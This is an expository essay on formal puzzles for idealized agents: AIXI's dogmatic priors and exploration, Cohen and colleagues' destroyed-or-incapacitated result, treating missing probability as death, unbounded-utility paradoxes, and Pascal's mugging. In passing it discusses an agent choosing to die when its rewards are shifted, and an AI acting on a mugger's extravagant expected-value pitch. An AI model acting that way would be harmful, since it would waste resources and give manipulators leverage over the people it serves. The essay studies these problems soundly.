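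The agent can follow π even when it expects a poor immediate result. Leike and Hutter consider a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct guess of the next bit and 0 for each wrong one. If π gets every third bit right, an agent with the corresponding dogmatic prior averages 1/3 per guess, while random guessing would average 1/2. Since the agent learns to predict its own rewards, it can come to expect that a guess will be wrong and make it anyway, because it expects to lose all later rewards if it departs from π. An agent that cared only about the next reward would lose nothing by changing such a guess, and would do well at this task.

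A dogmatic hypothesis, like a malign one, predicts perfectly as long as the agent obeys. But it contains no schemers, and it never has to make a false prediction that anyone observes.

### Can a better machine prevent this?

On an ordinary machine, a program that describes the levers, the policy "always pull A" and the punishment would usually be longer than one that describes only the levers. If it were 20 bits longer, the agent would assign hell a probability of about one in a million and would try B at once. So this problem depends on an unlucky or rigged choice of machine.

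One might require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can imitate each other using short interpreters. The indifference prior fails this test when the agent's lifetime is long, because its machine needs m extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The dogmatic prior can come much closer to passing. According to Leike and Hutter, its machine needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is about five bits for the levers. For the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the interpreter has to describe the universal machine, the policy and the threshold, and the last two can be very short. The test also doesn't specify which reference machine to use.

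Young points out that if some class of universal machines is especially suitable for induction, that class can't allow arbitrary weights on hypotheses. This rules out the arbitrary reweighting that the dogmatic prior relies on, but it doesn't determine which weights to keep.

Bayesian agents other than AIXI can have this problem too. For example, an agent that chooses among slot machines can get stuck on any machine that sometimes pays, if its prior makes the others look bad enough. Leike and Hutter mention an important exception, in which every hypothesis lets the agent get from any state to any other and the agent looks further ahead as time passes. Such a class of hypotheses contains no hell, and the agent has more and more time to recover from an experiment.

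### In what sense is AIXI the best agent?

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its value in ξ, which is its average performance over all computable environments, weighted toward simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, as long as the test uses the same universal machine as AIXI.

With a different machine, AIXI can score close to zero. Suppose AIXI starts by pulling A. Leike and Hutter's proof uses an environment that sends any agent that starts this way to hell and gives all others a reward of 1 forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight and the original mixture has the rest, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts by pulling B scores at least 0.999. With a suitable dogmatic prior, an agent that does nothing is almost as intelligent as any agent can be.

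Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, still treat AIXI as the strongest known theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence. They mean that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, though other agents can earn more in some environments. They say that theorists often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but acknowledge that it may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. This would help the agent in the lever example if the data came from someone who had pulled B, but not if it covered only lever A. The bound holds for any fixed machine, but Leike and Hutter's results mean that we can't use it to choose one.

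Another standard, Pareto optimality, avoids averaging. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal if the class of environments includes all computable ones.

Leike and Hutter suppose that another policy does better than π in some environment and worse in none. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. They construct an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The other policy does worse than π here, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program has to store only one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call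 it a "buddy environment", and every policy has such environments, including one that always pulls A.

### Exploration as a repair

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that no policy can be optimal in all environments. Theorists therefore use a weaker standard called asymptotic optimality, which requires the gap between the agent's value and the best value still available to shrink to zero in every computable environment. According to Meulemans and colleagues, researchers once conjectured that AIXI would meet this standard, but Laurent Orseau and others showed that it can fail. Several agents do better by exploring more than AIXI would.

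Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, draws one hypothesis at random according to the agent's current probabilities. The agent acts as though that hypothesis were true for a while, then draws again. In the two-lever example, the agent draws the 5% hypothesis about once in 20 draws. It then pulls B, receives 1, and discards the hell hypothesis for good. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected gap shrinks to zero, whatever positive weights the prior gives. But the prior still affects how long this takes. AIXI's class of hypotheses includes the mixture ξ, so a prior could give ξ 99% of the weight. Thompson sampling would then behave like AIXI most of the time.

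The agent BayesExp explores whenever it expects to gain more information than a threshold, which it lowers over time. One pull of B would give it about 0.29 bits of information on average, so it pulls B once the threshold falls below that. An optimistic agent acts on the most favorable hypothesis that its evidence has not ruled out, so it pulls B immediately. A Bayesian agent can fail to become optimal even when it has finitely many hypotheses, but *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) proves that an optimistic agent in that case eventually acts optimally at every step.

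Occasional random actions can also be enough. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) study an agent that predicts the rewards of its own actions directly, without a model of the environment. At each step, it has a small fixed chance of choosing its action at random. If that chance is 1%, it takes about 200 steps on average to pull B at random. Kim and Lee prove that designers can make such an agent eventually stay as close to optimal as they like, provided that its hypotheses include the true pattern of its own rewards. Randomness matters here because no agent that always makes the same choice after the same history can guarantee ending up within less than 1/4 of the best value in every computable environment.

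### What if the dogma is true?

Each of these agents would also pull B if B really led to hell. The agent that sticks to lever A is choosing sensibly given its beliefs, because it expects 0.1 from A and only 0.05 from B. It can't find out whether B leads to hell without pulling it.

Asymptotic optimality gives no protection here. An agent in hell receives no reward whatever it does, so all its actions are optimal and it satisfies the definition. Leike and colleagues guarantee that an agent's average loss per step shrinks to zero only in environments that let it recover from its mistakes.

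Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that the danger is general. An agent that permanently gives up some course of action can't tell whether that course has since begun to bring the maximum reward forever. To be optimal in either case, it must keep trying everything. If it keeps getting opportunities to do something that carries at least a 1% chance of destroying it, it will keep taking some of them, and its chance of surviving a thousand such attempts is at most about 0.00004.

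The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or in a position where none of its actions could destroy it. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can nearly always find a way to destroy itself. They assume the agent can't already be earning close to the maximum reward forever, since such an agent would have no reason to explore.

Ordinary Bayesian agents sometimes do well to leave options untried. Leike and colleagues describe a set of slot machines. One might always pay 0.999, another 1, and the other 999 nothing, and the agent knows only which machine pays 0.999. Over a thousand pulls, an agent that stays with that machine earns about 1 unit less than one that knows the best machine. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines before finding the best one and loses about 500 units.

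Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. The agent sometimes lets the mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero. The agent benefits from the mentor's caution, but it is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. If the mentor never pulls B, the agent may never learn that B gives a reward of 1.

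### Missing probability as death

AIXI's hypotheses are semimeasures, so their probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than 1. An agent that calculates expected values has to decide what the missing probability is worth.

The probabilities that a universal prior assigns to the possible next percepts can sum to less than one. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. The agent chooses an action after each percept, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again. They prove that AIXI treats this possibility exactly like entering a state that gives zero reward forever, although AIXI's definition includes no such state.

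As a result, whether the agent prefers to die depends on the range of its rewards. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can either live on, with an average reward of 0.3, or take an action that is certain to kill it. Dying is worth 0, so it lives. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −0.7 and dying is still worth 0, so it chooses to die. Normally, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change an agent's preferences. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this effect to make an agent destroy itself if it became dangerously capable, though they concede that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

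Survival also makes AIXI overconfident that it is safe. Suppose two hypotheses differ only in that one gives the agent a 10% chance of dying at each step. Surviving 100 steps multiplies the odds in favor of the safe hypothesis by about 38,000. No percept can shift the odds back, because only death would confirm the danger, and a dead agent observes nothing. Martin and colleagues prove that if AIXI survives, the chance of death it expects on the path it actually follows shrinks to zero, however dangerous that path is.

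Yet the agent may keep fearing dangers it avoids. If AIXI can either take a safe action or jump off a cliff, it never jumps, and it learns nothing about the cliff from its safe actions. As with the levers, the agent never tests its belief, but here the belief is true and keeps the agent alive.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death. A program that stops producing output may be a predictor that has run out of predictions. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, they consider treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability to possible futures. It can compare policies by their lowest expected utility under any distribution in the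 set. The Choquet integral, a way of averaging when the probabilities of separate outcomes may not sum to one, gives this lowest value.

If no reward is negative and zero is a possible reward, the worst future gives zero reward forever, as death does, so the two readings give the same values. They can give different values when those conditions fail, as in an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous". Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the percept never arrives and the interaction ends. The reward at step t has a discount factor of 2⁻ᵗ. Halving every reward would bring them into AIXI's usual range without changing any comparison.

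Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Under the death reading, always taking action 2 brings a reward of 2 at step t only if the agent receives t percepts in a row, which has probability 2⁻ᵗ. This policy is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent should take action 1.

Under the ignorance reading, even the worst future gives a reward of 1 at every step, because that is the lowest reward in this environment. Always taking action 2 then has a guaranteed value of 1, plus 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 for the rewards of 2 that arrive, so the agent should take action 2. Solomonoff used a third option, rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, which removes the danger.

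| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no reward afterward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst possible rewards | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 |

The ignorance reading also prevents the reversal that Martin and colleagues found. If designers subtract 1 from every reward, they lower the value of the worst possible future by the same amount, so the agent gains no reason to seek an end. But if the environment really can kill the agent, the ignorance reading leads it to choose badly in the perilous example. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

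### An agent that waits forever

Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to utility functions that can depend on the whole history, and show that there may then be no best policy. In their example, the agent can press a button at any step, and only the first press counts. Pressing at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t, with no discounting, so pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 1,000 gives 0.999. Pressing one step later is always better, just as every one of de Finetti's cut-offs for the infinite lottery has a better one after it, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

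An agent may have no best policy even when every payoff is below 1. To rule this out, Wyeth and Hutter require utility to be continuous, which means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to it. Discounting has this effect. If each step of delay reduces the payoff by 10%, the best time to press is step 4.

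## Why can unbounded utility leave expected utility undefined?

The continuity requirement in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* also makes utility bounded, because Wyeth and Hutter's agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step. Without a bound, an agent's expected utility can be infinite or undefined even though every possible outcome has finite utility. This is a worse problem than having no best policy.

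### An infinite expectation

In the St Petersburg game, which goes back to a 1713 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ. The probability of that is 2⁻ⁿ, so each possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected value:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows without bound, so an agent that maximizes expected winnings would pay any finite price to play, even though it has a 75% chance of winning 4 or less.

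If the prizes are money, the agent may value each extra coin less than the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces this answer to Gabriel Cramér, who suggested in 1728 that the value of money might grow as the square root of the amount. The game above would then be worth about the same as a guaranteed 5.8 coins. But raising the prizes to 4ⁿ coins brings the problem back, because the square root of 4ⁿ is 2ⁿ. Modern versions therefore state the prizes in units of utility.

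The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that no bank could pay unlimited prizes. This objection doesn't help an agent that gives the offer even a one-in-a-billion chance of being genuine, since a billionth of an infinite sum is still infinite. The agent also can't tell good offers from better ones, because a ticket for the game, a 10% chance of a ticket, and a ticket with 1 added to every prize all have the same infinite expected utility.

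Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that the game has no fair price of any kind. A version that pays nothing after n tails in a row is worth n. For every n, the full game never pays less than this version and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than any finite amount. But a price above every finite amount would exceed whatever the game paid, so it would not be fair either.

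They illustrate this with a woman called Lin, who values each dollar equally and holds a ticket for a game that hasn't been played. A stranger offers her $100 to swap it for a ticket to a second game, played with its own coin. The trip to make the swap costs $50, less than the $100 she would receive, so she sets out. When she arrives, she learns that the second ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the second ticket had won, so she could have foreseen the loss before she left.

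### A sum that depends on its order

The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced the Pasadena game in 2004. The coin is the same, but the player wins 2ⁿ/n if the number of tosses is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n if it is even. In the order of the tosses, the expected value is

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − … = ln 2, or about 0.69.

If we take one gain and then two losses each time, the same terms give

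1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + … = ½ ln 2, or about 0.35.

The gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses, so we can get any total we like by reordering the terms. Nover and Hájek imagine writing the payoffs on cards, one for each possible number of tosses, and dropping the cards. Picking them up in a different order hardly seems to change the game.

The standard definition of expected value totals gains and losses separately, then subtracts the losses from the gains. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, explains that the result is infinite if only one total is infinite, and undefined if both are. The expectation is therefore infinite for the St Petersburg game and undefined for the Pasadena game. *Putting Expectations in Order* (2007) argues that decision theory is right to be sensitive to order. It says the problem with the Pasadena game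 is that the theory gives several conflicting answers, rather than none.

The problem also affects other choices because, as Wilkinson points out in *The unexpected value of the future*, any positive probability of a Pasadena game leaves an agent's whole expectation undefined. Suppose choosing either of two breakfast cereals leaves the same tiny chance that someone will one day play the game for moral stakes. The two choices don't even count as equally good under expected value theory, because an undefined quantity isn't equal to itself.

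Wilkinson takes seriously the objection that we know nobody will ever play such a game, and he thinks a model of the distant future makes a stronger case. The model adds up the value of isolated clusters of life that can keep reproducing. As the totals get larger, whether good or bad, their probabilities fall so slowly that the positive and negative parts of the expectation are both infinite. He calls the resulting gamble the Aquila game. He describes the model as speculative, but giving it any positive probability is enough to leave expected utility undefined.

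### Two envelopes

A proper prior kept Ann and Ben from both paying to exchange lottery tickets. Broome (1995), in *The two-envelope paradox*, showed that a proper prior doesn't always prevent this when the prizes can grow fast enough.

Suppose someone puts 2ⁿ units of utility in one envelope and 2ⁿ⁺¹ in another, shuffles them, and gives one to Ann and one to Ben. The pair has probability

P(n) = (1/3) × (2/3)ⁿ, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

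These probabilities sum to 1. Each is the chance of getting exactly n tails before the first head with a coin that lands tails two thirds of the time.

Ann opens her envelope and finds 8. The pair is either (4, 8), with a prior of 12/81, or (8, 16), with a prior of 8/81. She was equally likely to receive either envelope, so the odds are 3 to 2 that Ben has the smaller amount. On average, his envelope is worth

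0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 16 = 8.8.

The same calculation gives Ben's envelope an expected value of 1.1 times her amount whenever she finds more than 1. If she finds 1, Ben must have 2. So whatever she finds, she will pay 5% of it to exchange. Ben reasons the same way and also pays. The exchange doesn't change the total in the two envelopes, so together they have lost both fees.

Whether Ann gains by always switching depends on how we add up the cases:

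| Cases grouped by | Ann's total expected gain |
|---|---|
| The amount in Ann's envelope | Infinite |
| The amount in Ben's envelope | Minus infinity |
| The pair of amounts | Zero |

In *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, Chalmers (1994) proves that this can't happen if the expected amount in an envelope is finite. In that case, always switching gains nothing on average, so some amounts must be worth keeping. With Broome's prior, the expected amount is infinite, so any amount Ann finds is less than she expected. Chalmers later wrote that his analysis resolved the numerical puzzle but not the puzzle about what to do.

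Before Ann opens her envelope, the two envelopes are alike, and she has no reason to pay for a swap. Yet she knows that she will want one as soon as she looks. Ackermans concludes that we should doubt the rule that favors switching early, which is to choose an act if its expected gain is positive in each of a list of cases that covers every possibility. *Exchange paradox* also finds no reason to switch in a similar game, because the overall sum doesn't converge. Neither argument rules out paying for a swap after she has looked.

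### Worlds that pay more than they cost

An agent with a universal prior doesn't need anyone to offer it these games. Suppose it sees a 0 or a 1 each day, and its utility is the number of 1s before the first 0, or zero if the 1s never stop. A program can print 2ʲ ones followed by zeros, and only has to store j. A simple code writes 1,000 in 19 bits and 2,000 in 21. If the rest of the program takes 100 bits, then:

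- for j = 1,000, the weight is 2⁻¹¹⁹ and the utility is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which adds 2⁸⁸¹ to the expected utility
- for j = 2,000, the weight is 2⁻¹²¹ and the utility is 2²⁰⁰⁰, which adds 2¹⁸⁷⁹

These terms grow without limit, so the expected utility is infinite.

A designer might try a prior that falls much more steeply with program length. The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that this fails for a very large class of priors. He considers an agent that has tried finitely many inputs to an unknown function and is about to try another. It cares about the number that comes out. He makes three assumptions:

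- Every computable function that fits the data has a positive probability.
- If we number all programs, some computable formula gives a positive lower limit for the probability of the function that program n computes.
- The size of the agent's utility is always at least as large as some computable function that has no upper limit.

The prior itself needn't be computable. Under these assumptions, the sum for the expected utility of the new input never converges.

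The proof uses a fast-growing function B, where B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs prints when given the new input, ignoring programs that never stop. B resembles the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. No computable function can stay at or above B from some point on. If one did, adding a large enough constant would give a computable function F that was greater than B everywhere. Stephen Kleene proved that a program can be written to compute its own number, so we could write one that finds its number p and prints F(p). Since this is one of the first p programs, B(p) would be at least F(p), which contradicts F being greater than B everywhere.

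De Blanc then constructs a hypothesis from each program n that stops. The hypothesis reproduces the agent's data so far. When it receives the new input, it runs program n and searches for an output whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the number the program printed.

A computer can do this translation, so there is a computable function q(n) such that every hypothesis made from the first n programs has a probability of at least 1/q(n). Since q is computable, B(n) is at least q(n) for infinitely many n. For each such n, one of the first n programs prints B(n). The hypothesis made from that program has a utility of at least B(n) in absolute value and a probability of at least 1/q(n), so its term in the sum has an absolute value of at least 1. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

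### Agents that act forever

In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc extends the theorem to an agent that acts and perceives forever, like AIXI. Its utility depends on the whole sequence of percepts. De Blanc calls this utility "computably unbounded from above" if a program can compute, from the beginning of a sequence, a lower bound on utility that holds however the sequence continues, and if some beginnings give arbitrarily large bounds. The agent that counts 1s meets this condition until it sees a 0, which fixes its utility.

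The theorem has three cases, which hold for every policy the agent could follow:

| Utility is computably unbounded | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Above | Infinite or undefined |
| Below | Minus infinity or undefined |
| Above and below | Undefined |

More experience doesn't solve the problem if utility is unbounded over the futures that remain possible. There are always computable worlds that fit the record so far and bring enormous utility later. Bayes' rule doesn't lower the weight of a world that predicted the record with certainty.

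A commenter on the LessWrong post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* sketches a shorter argument that applies to the universal prior. One program can choose a target utility at random, with St Petersburg odds, and then search for an outcome that reaches the target. The universal prior gives this program a positive weight, so the agent always has some chance of playing a St Petersburg game.

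### Which assumption to give up

De Blanc thinks the simplest answer may be to bound utility. If every outcome has a utility between 0 and 100, so does every gamble. A standard axiom of expected utility theory offers some support. It requires that if B is better than A and worse than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be 1 unit, B be 2 units and C be a St Petersburg ticket. Any lottery with a positive chance of the ticket is better than B, and a lottery with zero chance of it gives only 1 unit, so none is exactly as good as B. But someone who thinks value has no limit can reject the axiom for such gambles.

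In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) objects that bounding utility changes an agent's choices even when nothing is infinite, because extra happy lives must eventually count for less.

A second answer is to consider only finitely many programs. If each leads to a finite utility, the sum is finite. Penalizing programs for running time, as a speed prior does, isn't enough to keep the sum finite if utility is the number a program prints. A program can print 2ⁿ in binary, as a 1 followed by n zeros, in roughly n steps, which adds only about log₂ n bits to its penalty.

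Several commenters on the LessWrong post would instead make huge payoffs improbable in proportion to their size, which they call a leverage penalty. Such a prior can give every computable world a positive probability and still have finite expectations. But by de Blanc's theorem, no computable formula can then give a positive lower bound on those probabilities. Two agents with the same evidence but different utility functions would also need different priors. One participant asked how an agent with this kind of prior could learn that its choices affect 10¹⁰⁰ future people.

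De Blanc also suggests using an uncomputable utility function, such as the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's percepts. This utility is unbounded, yet he says every policy has finite expected utility. That is true for the steep prior he uses as an illustration, which gives program number i a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁱ, but not for the universal prior. A program can store a record of k coin tosses. Nearly all such records have a complexity of about k or more, and their combined weight is about 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the complexity of the number k. They add about k × 2^(−K(k)) to the expected utility, which is enormous for a number like 2¹⁰⁰⁰ that has a short description.

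Finally, the agent could care about the world instead of its percepts. De Blanc himself doubts the percept assumption, and compares an agent that cares only about its percepts to a person who cares only about how he perceives his family, not about the family itself. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that cares about the world, but that agent's expected utility still isn't guaranteed to be finite. If utility is the number of happy people in the world, for example, short programs can still generate worlds with vast populations.

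### Choosing without expectations

An agent with unbounded utility can still make some choices. If one game pays 1 more than the St Petersburg game however the coin lands, the agent can prefer it by dominance, the rule that an option is better if it turns out better in every case. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* takes dominance as the most basic requirement on preferences and builds decision theory from there. The usual axioms don't guarantee that preferences follow dominance. Hájek and Nover (2008), in *Complex Expectations*, report a proof by Terrence Fine that the axioms allow any finite values for the Pasadena and Altadena games. An agent could therefore value the Pasadena game above the Altadena game, even though the Altadena game pays 1 more in every case.

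Stochastic dominance compares the probabilities of prizes instead of comparing payoffs case by case. Compared with a fair coin, a coin that lands heads only 40% of the time makes long games more likely, so the player is at least as likely to win any given prize or better, and more likely to win the large ones. The agent can therefore prefer the biased coin even though both expectations are infinite. But if the biased game paid slightly less than the fair one for some very rare result, perhaps neither game would dominate the other.

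Dominance also becomes dangerous when the prizes are themselves gambles. *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* gives a general argument, which a ticket with these prizes can illustrate:

| Prize | Probability | Replace the prize with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | A 50% chance of 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | A 50% chance of 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | A 50% chance of 9 |
| 9 | 1/16 | A 50% chance of 27 |

The table continues forever, and a player who misses the new prize gets 0. Every replacement is an improvement. For example, a 50% chance of 3 is worth 1.5, while the prize it replaces is worth 1. But the new ticket pays 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on, exactly like the old one, so an agent that applied dominance to these replacements would have to prefer the ticket to itself.

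Another approach is to average the difference between two options. Colyvan's relative expected utility compares their payoffs in each possible case. A game that always pays 1 more than the St Petersburg game is worth exactly 1 more. If it pays 1 less when the first head comes on toss 100, and 1 more otherwise, it is worth just under 1 more. Later versions compare outcomes at every rank, such as the median of one option with the median of the other. *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations* defends an amended theory of this type. These rules can't determine whether the Pasadena game is better than nothing, because the difference between the two is the game itself. Wilkinson thinks this makes them inadequate for decisions about human extinction, which change the probability that there is a long future at all.

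The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed valuing a game at the amount that its average payoff over many plays is very likely to be close to. This gives the Pasadena game a value of 0.69, but it leaves the Aquila game's value undefined, because averaging many plays of that game doesn't narrow the range of likely results. An agent that will play only once may also have no reason to care about the long-run average.

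Wilkinson's own rule cuts off the same small probability of the best and worst results, then lets that probability shrink to zero. The Aquila game is symmetric, so its value under this rule is zero.

| Rule | Altadena or Pasadena? | Pasadena or nothing? | Aquila or nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Altadena | No answer | No answer |
| Average difference | Altadena | No answer | No answer |
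| Long-run average | Altadena | Pasadena | No answer |
| Equal cuts at both ends | Altadena | Pasadena | Equally good |

For a Cauchy distribution centered on zero, equal cuts give a value of 0, but cutting off half as much probability at the top as at the bottom gives about 0.22. Wilkinson defends equal cuts on the grounds that only they value every symmetric gamble at its center. In *Symmetries of Value*, Goodsell (2025) studies a principle that supports this choice, which is that turning every gain into an equal loss and every loss into an equal gain should reverse the ranking of options. This swap leaves a gamble that is symmetric around zero unchanged, so the gamble can't be better or worse than nothing. A drawback of Wilkinson's rule, in the version that also uses differences, is that mixing each of two options with the same third gamble can change which of them is better.

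Ord instead extends the number system with hyperreal numbers, which include many infinite quantities. If we add up the St Petersburg game's expected value in order of prize size, we get about log₂ ω, where ω is an infinite number. A 50% chance of a ticket is then worth half as much as a ticket. If we add it up toss by toss, we get ω, which is infinitely larger, so the value still depends on the order. Russell and Isaacs' argument also applies here. A sure prize worth log₂ ω would be better than anything the game could pay, so it can't be a fair price for a ticket.

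For an agent with a universal prior, even comparing policies by their expected difference in utility may not help. The worlds in de Blanc's proof ignore what the agent does, so they cancel out when it compares two policies. But each of these worlds has two variants, only slightly longer to describe, one that gives the huge utility only if the agent's next action is 0 and one that gives it only if the action is 1. Together, the first variants make action 0 infinitely better and the second make action 1 infinitely better, so the expected difference between the two actions is also undefined.

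## Should tiny probabilities of vast payoffs decide what an agent does?

Even when an agent's expected utility is finite, one extremely improbable possibility may outweigh all the others if its payoff is large enough. The agent will then spend its resources pursuing an outcome that almost certainly won't happen.

Small probabilities often deserve attention. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, describes a woman with a slight cough who skips her mother's birthday because she might have COVID-19 and infect her grandfather. She is probably disappointing her mother without protecting anyone, but her choice is sensible. The dispute is over whether this kind of reasoning has a limit.

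### Pascal's mugging

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, each added arrow repeats the previous operation. Thus 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, while 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, which involves an infinite reward in heaven, but the stakes here are finite.

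Huge numbers can have short descriptions, so the universal prior's penalty for length is far too small to offset the promised payoff. Yudkowsky illustrates this with smaller numbers in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). If the stranger offers to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, an agent can ignore him as long as his story takes well over 332 bits to specify, because 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If he offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰), the agent can ignore him only if his story takes more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits, but the story is hardly longer than before.

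A common reply is that the stranger might just as easily do the opposite of what he says, so the possibilities cancel, but they would have to cancel almost perfectly. If the chance of saving a googolplex of people by paying exceeded the chance of killing them by only 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the difference would still outweigh everything else the agent cares about. Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect such a balance, because the stranger's words are some evidence, however weak, about which outcome is more likely. He worried that an AI that calculated this way would act on whatever answer it got, even when a person would laugh at the stranger.

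*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the problem without exotic numbers. Pascal values every happy day equally, and the money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him. At first he protects himself by doubting larger promises more. He gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying ten times the money, but thinks a repayment of 2,000 times much less likely. The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has magic powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant, and Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal now expects to gain 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over his wallet.

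Pascal's mistake, if he made one, was to give every promise the same probability. Yudkowsky thinks this version misses his original problem, because he would readily put the probability that a stranger has magic powers below one in a quintillion (10¹⁸), which is low enough for him to refuse the offer.

A mugger can also make the argument without claiming magical powers. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) uses plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it. Russell quotes a 2003 argument in which Bostrom concludes that lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe by one part in 10²⁴ would do more good than saving a hundred thousand lives directly. On an expected-value calculation, that requires more than 10²⁹ future lives to be at stake.

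### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson offered a reason for doubting larger promises more. If N people's fates depend on one person's decision, hardly any of those people can be the one who decides. Someone who might be any of them should therefore give herself a chance of only about 1/N of being in that position. If q is the probability that the rest of the story is true, the expected number of lives she saves by paying is

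q × (1/N) × N = q.

Suppose a stranger promises to save N people in return for five dollars, and the probability that he will do so is q/N. The expected number of lives saved is then q, however large N is. If q is one in a billion, paying him saves a billionth of a life in expectation, whether he promises to save a thousand people or a googolplex.

Commenters proposed this leverage penalty to keep expected utilities finite, but it can't do that alone. An agent that gave probability 1/N to saving N people, for every N in some infinite list, would add one expected life for each item and get an infinite total. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity, so that the contributions shrink as the numbers become harder to specify.

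He objects that the penalty makes some truths impossible to learn. Suppose the agent refuses the stranger, who then opens a fiery hole in the sky showing himself beside a button that will save a googolplex of people. An agent whose prior was one in a googolplex would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence to believe him. A century of seeing, at a million bits per second, supplies about 3 × 10¹⁵. Long before the evidence was strong enough, the agent would find it more likely that its brain had malfunctioned. The same agent would have to reject a simple physical theory that fitted all the telescope data if the theory implied that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex of people.

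Yudkowsky later noticed that the agent's behavior may be more reasonable than its beliefs. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the stranger is honest, the probability that he can save N people rises from 1/N to about 10⁹/N. The expected number of lives saved is then about a billion, so the agent pays. It responds in proportion to the evidence and ignores how many lives the stranger promises to save. Yet it still believes that the stranger is almost certainly lying when it pays, which Yudkowsky finds suspicious. He would prefer an agent that took such evidence as a sign that its prior was wrong and revised it, but he admits that he can't specify this formally.

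The problem disappears at the scale of the visible universe. Suppose humanity's future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. About 10¹¹ people have lived on Earth so far, and Yudkowsky puts the prior probability of being in such an influential group at around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, which a person gets by looking around the room, provided that few others in the universe have experiences like hers. So the penalty gives no general reason to dismiss large but ordinary stakes, such as the survival of civilization.

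Hanson's reasoning also works only when the payoff affects many people. If the stranger promises one person a moment of unimaginably intense pleasure, nobody else could have been in her position, and the factor of 1/N has no justification.

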